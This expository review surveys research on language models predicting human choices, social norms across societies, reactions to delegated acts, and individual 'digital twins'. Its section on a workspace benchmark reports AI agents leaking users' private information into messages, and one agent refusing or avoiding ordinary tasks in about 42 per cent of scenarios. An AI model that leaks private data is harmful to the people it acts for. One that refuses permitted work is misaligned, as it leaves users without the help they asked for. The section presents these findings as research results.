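Da Pelo and colleagues tried to quantify the distinction between behaviour and mechanism. On a scale from 0 to 1, Centaur scored 0.96 for matching human performance on the two-step task but 0.17 for using the mechanisms that psychologists think people use. For example, people can hold three or four items in working memory, while Centaur can look back over the entire session. The overall score of 0.42 depends on the researchers' decision to give mechanisms half the weight.

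They also claimed that ordinary language models could match people's choices nearly as well as Centaur. They gave five models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a file about the rewards in the two-step task, and the models scored between 0.54 and 0.58. The researchers warn that these scores are not strictly comparable with Centaur's, because they estimated the probabilities by asking each question 150 times. A bigger problem is that the file included information about the reward on the trial the model was predicting. Without that information, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, almost as bad as guessing. The experiment gives little reason to think that an assistant could use a file of notes instead of fine-tuning.

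Binz and colleagues' best reply to the general objection is a case in which Centaur helped them find an explanation. In an earlier study, fewer than 100 people had chosen between products rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had taken the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A formula that blended the two rules was easy to understand and predicted choices as well as Centaur did. According to Orr and colleagues, the Centaur team had toned down its claim to have a unified model of cognition by the time the work was published.

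An assistant doesn't need a theory of the traveller's mind to predict which flight she will choose. In *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, Flórez Sánchez (2025) relates this view to reliabilism, the philosophical position that a good record of performance can justify a model even if nobody understands how it works. But that record covers only the conditions in which it was collected, and knowing the mechanisms helps in other conditions. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could repeat back a list of 256 digits, whereas people typically manage about seven. An assistant with that user model would expect the traveller to remember every flight it had read out to her. Orr and colleagues recommend using Centaur where mistakes do little harm, or where conditions are stable and no extrapolation is needed.

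### When the instructions change

A more serious objection for an assistant is that Centaur may predict well because it has learned statistical regularities in the responses, such as a tendency to press the same key twice, and makes too little use of what the person has been asked to do. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted responses much better than the cognitive models.

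Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran further tests on the four tasks Centaur predicts best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J. With the instructions missing or misleading, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. It also beat Llama, which had the correct instructions, on two of them. With only the sequence of keys, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial cues and does not truly understand instructions.

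Telling Centaur to choose J is a poor test of whether it understands instructions. The record that follows shows the participant pressing other keys too, so even a reader who understood the order perfectly would soon conclude that the participant was ignoring it. Deleting the instructions also leaves a good deal of information, because the record still shows the points that each choice earned. The test using only the sequence of keys is more informative. Centaur predicted choices from that sequence better than a specialised model that knew what the person had seen and won, so part of its advantage on the ordinary test probably comes from people's response habits.

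Centaur does use the instructions and context to some extent, because it predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that the research programme is still viable, since Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, but that the burden of proof has shifted. The Centaur team had not answered Live Science's questions about the criticism when the article appeared. Their original tests address part of the criticism, because a model that had only memorised patterns from particular experiments should have done poorly on the magic carpet version of the task, although that version changed only the story and kept the same rules.

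Regularities are useful to an assistant as long as they persist. If the traveller has booked the same airline nine times, she will probably book it again, and the model hardly needs to capture why. But if her employer announces that it will pay only for the cheapest fare, a user model that relies on her past bookings will keep predicting the old airline when the assistant most needs a new prediction. Liu and Ding's results suggest this risk but don't measure it, because they had no records of people who had actually received the changed instructions.

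### Predicting reactions to the assistant's own actions

An assistant also changes the situation when it chooses what to offer, what to mention and what to do without asking. Predicting how people will react to these choices is harder than predicting recorded behaviour, even with a large and accurate set of records.

One difficulty is that the people who chose the recorded actions may have used information that the records leave out. Suppose a model learns from the bookings of human travel agents. Half of all travellers are early risers, who accept a six o'clock flight 90 per cent of the time, and the others accept it 20 per cent of the time. The agents know their customers, so they make 90 out of every 100 such offers to early risers. In the records, people accept 83 of those 100 offers. If the assistant relies on that rate and offers the flight to everyone, only 55 per cent will accept.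 The model correctly predicted how often people accept when agents choose who gets the offer, but the assistant needed to know how often they would accept if everyone got it. The model could avoid the error if the records also showed who gets up early.

Psychology experiments largely avoid this problem because the experimenter decides what participants see, usually without knowing anything about them. This gives Psych-101 an advantage over booking records or chat logs. However, its experiments are mostly games about learning and decision-making, while an assistant performs other kinds of actions, such as rescheduling a dinner.

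A dataset with more varied experiments may help. In 2025, Akaash Kolluri and colleagues released SocSci210, which contains 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 social science experiments. Many of these compare how people react to different messages or situations, which is closer to what an assistant has to predict. Fine-tuning on the dataset brought a model's predictions for entirely new studies 26 per cent closer to people's responses. The improvement was 71 per cent when the model had trained on some conditions of a study and had to predict the others. An assistant's predictions should therefore be better for a variation on something people have already reacted to than for something new. Binz and colleagues are collecting Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101, and want it to include social psychology and economic games, along with participants' ages and personality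 traits.

Prediction errors do more harm when an assistant uses the predictions to plan. Suppose an assistant can word an offer in ten ways, each of which would persuade half of all users, and the predicted rates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The assistant picks the wording with the highest predicted rate, which will be about 65 per cent on average, but that wording still persuades only 50 per cent of users. A test on recorded behaviour would not show this bias, because the model's errors do not affect which cases it is tested on.

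People may also change their behaviour because the assistant learns from it, as in the paperclip example. If the traveller notices that the assistant always books the last flight she looked at, she may start looking at flights in a different order.

### Models trained to write like users

Centaur predicts key presses, but an assistant that works through conversation also needs to predict what its user will write. In 2025, Tarek Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8B to do this. They took the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which had only learned to continue text, and fine-tuned it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They trained it to write the user's side of a conversation, whereas chatbot developers normally train a model to write the assistant's side. Given the conversation so far and a short description of what the user wants,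 the model either writes the user's next message or ends the conversation.

Naous and colleagues wanted to replace the common practice of telling an ordinary assistant model to play the user. They reported that better assistants tended to make worse simulated users. This is probably because developers train assistants to give complete, well-organised and cooperative answers, whereas real users make typing errors and leave out important details, which they add later when the first answer disappoints them.

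In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues more broadly for starting from base models. Their training minimises the same kind of penalty as Centaur's, over text by a huge number of people, so it favours predictions that reflect how varied those people are. Assistant training rewards responses that score well, which concentrates probability on a narrow range of polite and helpful ones. Kang compared base models with their assistant versions in seven model families, using conversations from Reddit, two collections of chatbot logs and two sets of task-oriented dialogues. The base models gave higher probability to what people actually wrote, and their own messages were more varied. Kang concludes that many reported failures of simulated users come from using the wrong kind of model rather than from a limit of language models in general.

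A base model can be hard to control because it isn't trained to stick to the user's task. Kang's tandem model addresses this by having the base model write several possible messages and an assistant model choose one without editing it. Kang reports that this keeps the base model's variety. The tandem model needs no fine-tuning on user records, whereas UserLM-8B learns from them how people talk to a chatbot.

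The WildChat logs are also limited because they record how people responded to ChatGPT as it was when the researchers collected the conversations. A newer assistant that asks more questions, or acts without asking, will get kinds of replies that the logs rarely contain. A developer who uses UserLM-8B to test such an assistant is again trying to predict how people would react to something they have not yet experienced.

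## Predicting what people find socially appropriate

An assistant can predict a traveller's choices correctly and still embarrass her, for example by moving a dinner in a way that her colleague finds rude. To avoid this, it also has to predict social norms, the shared and mostly unwritten standards of how appropriate a behaviour is in a situation. Language models predict these norms much better than they predict choices between gambles, at least when predicting what the average American thinks.

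### The average American rating

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings of 555 scenarios by 555 people in the United States. Each scenario put one of 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, in one of 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers asked four language models to estimate each scenario's average rating to two decimal places. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged its answers.

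The table shows how far each model was from the average on a typical scenario and how many participants were further away. The last column rounds the models' estimates to whole numbers, which is fairer because people could only give whole numbers.

| Model | Mean error in points | Participants with a larger error | Participants with a larger error, estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
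| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

However, the models had to estimate the average rating, while each person gave their own. Suppose someone knows the norms perfectly, but their ratings scatter around them with a standard deviation of 2. If the scatter follows a bell curve, they will miss the average by 2 × √(2/π), or about 1.6 points, which is more than twice GPT-4.5's error. The real ratings varied by about that much. The typical standard error of the averages was 0.32, and multiplying it by the square root of 40 gives a standard deviation of 2.0. GPT-4.5 could therefore have beaten all 555 people even if they all knew the norms better.

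Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness reports what a person perceives the shared norm to be, not her own preference, so her distance from the average is an error. This is plausible for some scenarios, since someone who loves shouting can still say that it is inappropriate in church. But nobody asked the participants to guess what others would say. *Whose Norms?*, a study in five countries, asked separately what people would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. Strimling and colleagues accept that giving people and models the same task would be a useful further test.

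For an assistant, how close the models came to the average rating matters more than whether they beat individual people. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the average ratings. Its error of 0.68 is small on a ten-point scale, but a perfect predictor would have missed by only about 0.26, the error expected from using 40 ratings to estimate a population's average. GPT-5 accounted for slightly more of the variance (91 per cent), but its error was larger. It would therefore be slightly better at ranking acts by how appropriate people find them, but slightly worse at estimating the rating of each act.

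As with the robot-manners dataset, the overall score is good, but some individual predictions are far off. The next table gives each model's error on five of the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong. A negative number means that the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
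| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Only GPT-4.5 underrated how appropriate people find waving, but three of the four models underrated reading in church, and all four overrated kissing and underrated mumbling at the movies. Strimling and colleagues offer explanations, which they say are guesses. People may have taken "reading in church" to mean hymns and prayers, while the models treated it as a private activity that disturbs the service. The models may have underrated mumbling because it is generally considered rude, although at the movies it is the considerate way to talk. Novels and films may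 also make kissing in cinemas seem more acceptable than it is to people sitting nearby.

Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. Chance errors in the survey averages explain a little of this correlation because they affect every model's score in the same way, but with 40 ratings per scenario, they are too small to explain most of it. An assistant that averaged several models' estimates would therefore keep many of their mistakes.

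### Differences between societies

The traveller is going to Madrid, and her assistant may have to judge what people there find appropriate. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. In a survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Four language models estimated each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios.

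A model can get cultural differences wrong in two ways. Suppose people in three countries give flirting in a park average ratings of +1, 0 and −1. A model that estimates +0.5, 0 and −0.5 gets the order and relative spacing of the countries right but halves the differences between them, which Eriksson and colleagues call compression. A model that estimates −1, +1 and 0 has differences of the right size but assigns them to the wrong countries.

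They measured compression by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages, so a value of 1 means the model's differences between societies are the right size. To measure how well the pattern of differences matched, they correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies, separately for each scenario. The table gives both measures averaged over all scenarios. It also gives the correlation across scenarios within a single society, which shows how well a model distinguishes more acceptable behaviours from less acceptable ones in that society.

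| Model | Size of differences between societies (1 is correct) | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Respondents further from their society's average than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

The models made societies look far too similar and were poor at telling which societies were stricter about what. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance. Correcting for chance errors in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models did well within a society, where they exaggerated the differences between scenarios. A general tendency to give moderate numbers therefore does not fully explain why they made societies look too similar.

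In the American study, GPT-5 came closer to the average rating than 99 per cent of respondents. The last column shows that the same version beat only 55 per cent of respondents in the average society, and 5 per cent in the society where it did worst. The scenarios and rating scale were different, so the results are not strictly comparable. The task again favoured the model, because respondents gave their own opinions, yet nearly half of those in the average society did at least as well.

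Stretching the compressed estimates until they vary as much as the survey would mostly enlarge errors, because so many of the estimated differences point the wrong way. The best correction multiplies each estimated difference by the correlation divided by the compression ratio. This factor is 0.33 / 0.47, or about 0.7, with Gemini's averages and about 0.5 with those of the other models, so the correction makes the differences even smaller. For a scenario the model predicts well, it could make them larger.

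Some behaviours were much easier to predict than others. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was nearly the same for the other models. All of them did best on behaviours that respondents considered vulgar, even after Eriksson and colleagues allowed for how much societies differed over each scenario. One possible reason is that people write more about differences over kissing in public than about when it is acceptable to talk, though this is tentative with only 15 behaviours. If it is right, an assistant will be least reliable about ordinary conduct, which a traveller is less likely to look up.

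The main test used English prompts for every society, which may have understated the models' ability. For 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the researchers repeated the questions in the language of the local survey. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the mean error fell by at most 0.11 points. The predicted differences between societies also grew, which removed 22 to 69 per cent of the compression, depending on the model. But in a smaller test with four societies and four languages, the extra differences matched the survey better in only two of the models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation could not have caused the differences measured between them. None of the models reproduced those differences in English or in Arabic.

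When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. These default ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, and between 3 and 23 other societies matched them better. An assistant that doesn't specify the country therefore generally relies on a model's estimates of American norms.

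The models also had trouble estimating how norms had changed over time. The researchers compared the survey with one from the early 2000s and asked the models to estimate norms for both periods. Across the 26 societies and 120 scenarios that both surveys covered, the models got the direction of change right in 46 to 65 per cent of scenarios. Always guessing that norms had become more permissive would have been right in 56 per cent, and only Gemini did better.

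The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its samples did not represent whole populations. On average, 70 per cent of a society's respondents were students. But this mismatch with the public probably explains little of the models' failure. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students specifically, its correlation with the students' ratings was only 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. The survey's averages also agreed fairly well with representative surveys on questions about values, such as belief in God.

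Having people check a model's estimates for countries other than their own may not help either. In *Whose Norms?*, participants agreed with each other more about other countries than about their own. Reviewers from elsewhere could agree that an estimate for Spain looks right because they share a simplified picture of Spain.

### How people react when someone breaks a norm

An assistant can know that an act is inappropriate without knowing how people will react if the user does it. If the traveller cancels the dinner at the last minute, her colleague may complain, tell others or say nothing. People's expectations about such reactions are called second-order norms, or metanorms.

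In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected expectations of this kind from 871 people in the United States. They used 450 scenarios describing everyday norm violations, such as taking credit for somebody else's work. Participants said what the person who broke the norm would feel, and what observers would feel, would do and should do. The observers were family and close friends, colleagues and acquaintances, or strangers. Six language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

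People expected more restraint from observers who were less close to the offender. They chose "do nothing" 22 per cent of the time for close friends and family, 38 per cent for acquaintances and 60 per cent for strangers. They chose verbal or physical confrontation 35 per cent of the time for close friends and family, 12.5 per cent for acquaintances and 8 per cent for strangers. The models predicted too much punishment overall, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. The three smaller open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 per cent. The larger models did predict more inaction from strangers. When asked what observers should do, the models chose less gossip and more confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint.

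The models' answers also varied less than people's. Their ratings of how strong an emotion would be clustered around the middle of the scale, while people used the whole range. The models rarely predicted some reactions, such as observers feeling shame or guilt themselves. People expected this in about 19 per cent of responses about close friends and family and 9 per cent of those about strangers, while the models' figures were 4 to 11 per cent for close ties and close to zero for everyone else. A brother who is ashamed of what his sister did may apologise on her behalf or help repair the damage, and a model that predicts only that he will condemn her will miss this.

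Predictions of whether observers would punish the offender were worst for strangers. The average F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, was 0.48 for strangers and at least 0.69 for close ties. Part of this gap is probably due to people expecting strangers to punish less often, since F1 tends to be lower for rarer events.

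GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts about as inappropriate and as wrong as people did, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated them more leniently, so overly harsh judgments of the acts alone don't explain these errors. A test of appropriateness alone would have missed the problem.

The benchmark records how people expect others to behave, not how anyone behaved. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how much others enforce norms. If the participants did so here, their expectations were already too harsh, and the models' exaggerated predictions are even further from real behaviour. An assistant that expected the colleague to be furious about the cancelled dinner might write a grovelling apology or advise the traveller not to cancel at all. Rai and colleagues also worry that users who often ask for such predictions may come to believe that the people around them are less tolerant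 than they really are.

### Acts done on somebody's behalf

All these norms are about people acting for themselves. When an assistant sends the message about the dinner, the colleague also has to decide what she thinks of an assistant doing it.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured the difference in two experiments with money. In the first, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated each of the 11 possible ways to split £10 between a person who decides and a recipient who has no say, from very inappropriate to very appropriate. Half of the participants read that the person made the decision herself, and half that she had delegated it to a language model. Participants earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one in their group, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion.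 Participants in the American study of 555 scenarios had no such incentive.

Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But in 8 of the 11 cases, participants judged the same split less appropriate when a language model had made it. Even the equal split was rated 0.2 points lower on a scale from −1 to 1. Neighbouring answers on this scale are 0.67 points apart, so this is as if about 29 of every 100 people had chosen the next answer down. The drop was about the same when the recipient got £4, smaller when she got nothing, and not statistically significant when she got £8 or more.

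The second experiment, with 1,505 people in the United States, let the recipient reject the offer, in which case neither side got anything. Participants found it no less appropriate for a language model to reject a person's offer than for a person to do so. They found rejecting a low offer from a language model about as appropriate as rejecting the same offer from a person, but rejecting a generous offer, of 6 or more out of 10, was more appropriate if it came from a language model.

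These results don't show what people objected to. Neither experiment included a person who delegated the decision to another person, so part of the loss may come from disapproval of delegating at all. Both experiments also involved strangers dividing small sums. A colleague who knows how busy the traveller is may not mind a message from the traveller's assistant, or may mind it more, having expected to hear from a friend.

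An assistant nevertheless needs norms for assistants as well as for people. If its user model predicts how appropriate it would be for the traveller to do something, the assistant will tend to overestimate how appropriate it is to do the same thing for her. A designer cannot correct this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the loss was 0.2 for an equal split, about half that for the most selfish one, and absent when the language model rejected an offer. The description of the situation has to state who acts and for whom, and the predictions have to be tested against judgements of acts that assistants performed. Assistants that write messages and spend money are recent, so norms about them have had little time to settle. The robot-manners dataset covers acts by machines, but not acts in a person's name towards somebody else.

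### Sharing a user's information

An assistant acting for someone often has to tell other people about her. An airline may need to know that a traveller uses a wheelchair, and her colleague may need to know when she lands, but the colleague does not need to know the reason for a medical appointment on the same calendar page. Philosophers and computer scientists often analyse such cases with Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains that the theory describes a flow of information by its type, its sender, its recipient, the person it is about and the terms on which it is shared. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. The same fact can therefore be appropriate to share with one recipient but not another, so an assistant cannot protect the traveller's privacy with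 a fixed list of secrets.

An assistant's memory makes this harder, because something a user said in one conversation can turn up months later in another, for a different purpose. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* also cites findings that people share health details freely with chatbots and disclose more when they believe they are talking to a computer that does not judge them. So they may tell an assistant things they would not tell the people it writes to.

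Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested whether assistants respect these norms when they use a person's apps. They gave 15 AI agents the contents of a simulated workspace, including a calendar, messages and a to-do list, along with an ordinary request such as sending a colleague the list of office supplies. Each of the 117 scenarios, none of which involved an attacker, specified items that the agent's message had to include and items it had to leave out. The scenarios tested for three kinds of mistake: including private items next to the relevant ones, sending too much in response to a vague request, and sending something unsuitable for that recipient.

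The table shows some of the results. A message counted as a leak if it contained at least one forbidden item.

| Agent | Included everything required | Leaked something | Refused or avoided the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.1% | 60.7% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
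| Average of all 15 agents | 68.8% | 67.9% | – |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the recipient needed, but it leaked in nearly every scenario. Claude Opus 4.7 was almost as thorough and leaked in about one in seven. An agent that copies everything into its message will do well on any test that checks only whether the task is complete, so developers have to measure leaks separately. They also have to count refusals, because an agent can avoid leaks by refusing the task. One agent leaked in only 18.8 per cent of scenarios but refused or avoided the task in 41.9 per cent. When it attempted the task, it leaked 32.4 per cent of the time.

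The leak rates are a poor guide to how often assistants leak in everyday use. A search program generated variations on 28 hand-written requests and kept those in which other language models had completed the task and leaked something. The agents in the table were not used in this search, but they were tested on scenarios selected because similar models had leaked in them. Goel and Gurevych therefore treat the results as a ranking of agents rather than an estimate of real leak rates. Agents still leaked when they operated the apps themselves.

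Three simple interventions lowered the leak rate among attempted tasks by 33 to 36 percentage points, and the agents also included more of the required information. This suggests that the models could often recognise an inappropriate disclosure but did not apply that knowledge while working on the task. GPT-4o showed a similar gap in the story about the mouldy crisps.

The right answers in the test of assistants come from the generated scenarios, which specify what is inappropriate to share, whereas Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms compared models with the ratings of thousands of people. A sample of the scenarios was checked for coherence, and two human annotators agreed closely with the automatic scoring, but neither check measured what users would mind. An agent can therefore fail a scenario by mentioning a personal purchase that the user would have been happy for her colleague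 to see, and such a leak counts as much as one that reveals an illness.

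## From the average person to the individual user

A model can be right about people in general but wrong about the person an assistant works for. Suppose 60 per cent of travellers prefer an aisle seat and 40 per cent prefer a window. An assistant that always predicts the aisle books the wrong seat for 40 per cent of its users. If it instead gives the aisle a probability of 0.6, it matches travellers as a group exactly but still cannot tell which of them want the window. It needs information about each person to do that, and a model that uses this information well.

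Several research groups have tested whether language models can model a specific individual. They put information about a real person in the prompt, have the model answer questions as that person, and compare its answers with the person's own. Researchers call such a model a digital twin or a generative agent.

### Measuring accuracy for one person

Individual-level accuracy compares each prediction with the same person's answer. For questions with separate options, it is the share of exact matches. For answers on a scale, it is usually 1 minus the size of the error divided by the range of the scale. Predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Predicting the midpoint every time scores at least 0.5, so predictions can score fairly high without any knowledge of the person.

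Correlation across people measures whether people with higher predicted answers to a question also gave higher answers. It can improve while accuracy stays the same, as *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time and does not distinguish between them. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is equally far off but gets their order right.

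People do not always give the same answer twice, so researchers often divide a model's accuracy in predicting a person's answers by the person's consistency when answering again about two weeks later. The resulting ratio can make a weak result look strong. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. They built a simulated twin of each person from most of the answers and tested it on the rest. The twins were 71.7 per cent accurate and people were 81.7 per cent consistent, a ratio of 88 per cent. Random guessing was 59.2 per cent accurate, a ratio of 72 per cent.

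A more informative figure is (a − b) / (c − b), where a is the model's accuracy, b is the accuracy of a simple baseline and c is the person's consistency on a retest. This is the share of the gap between the baseline and the retest that the model closes. With random guessing as the baseline, the twins closed 56 per cent of the gap.

A model can also score higher than the retest. Suppose a traveller takes the aisle 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the window on a whim. Two of her choices will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts the aisle will be right 80 per cent of the time, which gives it a ratio of 80 to 68, or 1.18. A model with a ratio of 1 may therefore still have room to improve its predictions of her choices.

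### Labels, surveys and interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for money. They repeated the survey, questionnaire and games two weeks later. GPT-4o, with a participant's transcript in its prompt, gave the same survey answer as the participant 69 per cent of the time, while participants matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. Later work repeats the ratio of these two figures, 85 per cent, including *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a simulation of how adults judge Canada's AI strategy.

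A 2026 revision of the study repeats the test with Claude Opus 5.5 and compares different kinds of information about the person. The table gives the survey results, and its last column uses the most common answer to each question as the baseline.

| Source of the prediction | Same answer as the person | Divided by retest consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
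| Demographic labels | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

Knowing someone's age, gender, race and politics added about one correct answer in 100, while an interview added ten. Part of the gain from the interview came from looking up answers, since the transcripts stated the answer to about one question in ten. They also gave a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a student probably has no supervisor at work. The interview did not have to be long. Accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent when 80 per cent of the transcript was removed at random, and it was 68.7 per cent with a bullet-point summary.

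Surveys and interviews tied only in the revised version. In the original, interviews did clearly better, with a ratio of 0.85 compared with 0.76 for agents built from survey answers and games. But those agents could not see any answers in the same category as the question, whereas the survey-based agents in the revision could see every survey answer except those to the questions they were being asked. They may have caught up because they could draw on closely related answers, although the language model had also changed.

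No kind of information improved predictions in the games, where participants decided how much money to share or whether to trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic labels, 0.28 with an interview, and 0.29 with an interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and using participants' own choices from a retest gave 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the models choosing too rationally, as they also did when predicting choices about gambles. They suggest that interviews show the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money is at stake. An assistant that books flights faces the same difficulty, because it has to predict what the traveller will do as well as what she would tell an interviewer.

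The correlations make the personality predictions look more accurate than they are. With demographic labels alone, predicted traits correlated with people's real ones at 0.73, but the average error was 0.65 points, no better than predicting the average person every time. Peng and colleagues point out that the original study calculated correlations across questions for each person, not across people. A model can do well on this measure by predicting typical answers. In *Twin-2K-500*, for instance, people scored an average of 4.00 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.71 for neuroticism. The average error is more informative, and it fell to 0.47 with surveys and interviews combined.

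### Twins in new situations

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with the *Twin-2K-500* participants, measuring 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or accept an algorithm's hiring decision. They prompted GPT-4.1 with each person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and had it answer the same questions.

| Information in the prompt | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation across people |
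|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic labels | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation without personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

The 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographic labels, which was not statistically significant. They helped slightly in telling people apart. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins put two people in the right order 56 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for demographic labels. Changing the language model did not help much either. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

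These results seem to conflict with the ten-point gain from interviews. Partial credit for near misses explains some of the difference, since it pushes all the scores closer together. The difference in questions probably matters more. One survey answer about religion helps predict another, but the new studies tested reactions to material unlike anything in the twins' records. The extra information also did not help with the games in the interview study, which were unlike the interviews. So an assistant with a record of a traveller's flight bookings may predict her next flight well but be poor at predicting whether she would mind if it moved her dinner.

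Well-known experiments can also make twins look more accurate than they are. The twins reproduced a strong preference for the default option in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect the language model had learned the classic result from its training text.

An assistant already has the user's bookings and messages, so records of behaviour would be its most natural input, but there is little evidence on how well they work. Park and colleagues propose adding them to interviews, citing promising work with records of everyday computer use. The profiles built from screen activity described earlier were mostly judged by whether users agreed with them, rather than by how well they predicted choices. Centaur could use a person's earlier choices in the same experiment, but twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1 in the 19 new studies.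 According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), published research still lacked twins built from the kinds of data companies already hold, such as loyalty-programme records.

In the 19 studies, twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Richer information may reduce these gaps. In the interview study, the difference in accuracy between education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points with demographic labels to 2.7 with surveys and interviews.

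### Why twins vary too little

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no information about the person than to the person's own. Answers that vary too little can hide a large minority. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine that carries a 5 per cent risk of death but prevents a flu that kills 10 per cent of those who catch it. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 per cent of their twins.

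Models' survey answers vary less than people's, but more information about each person reduces the gap. In the interview study, the standard deviation of the models' answers was 0.70 times that of people's answers when the models had demographic labels, and 0.87 times when they had surveys and interviews. Peng and colleagues propose this ratio as a measure of progress, with 1 as the target.

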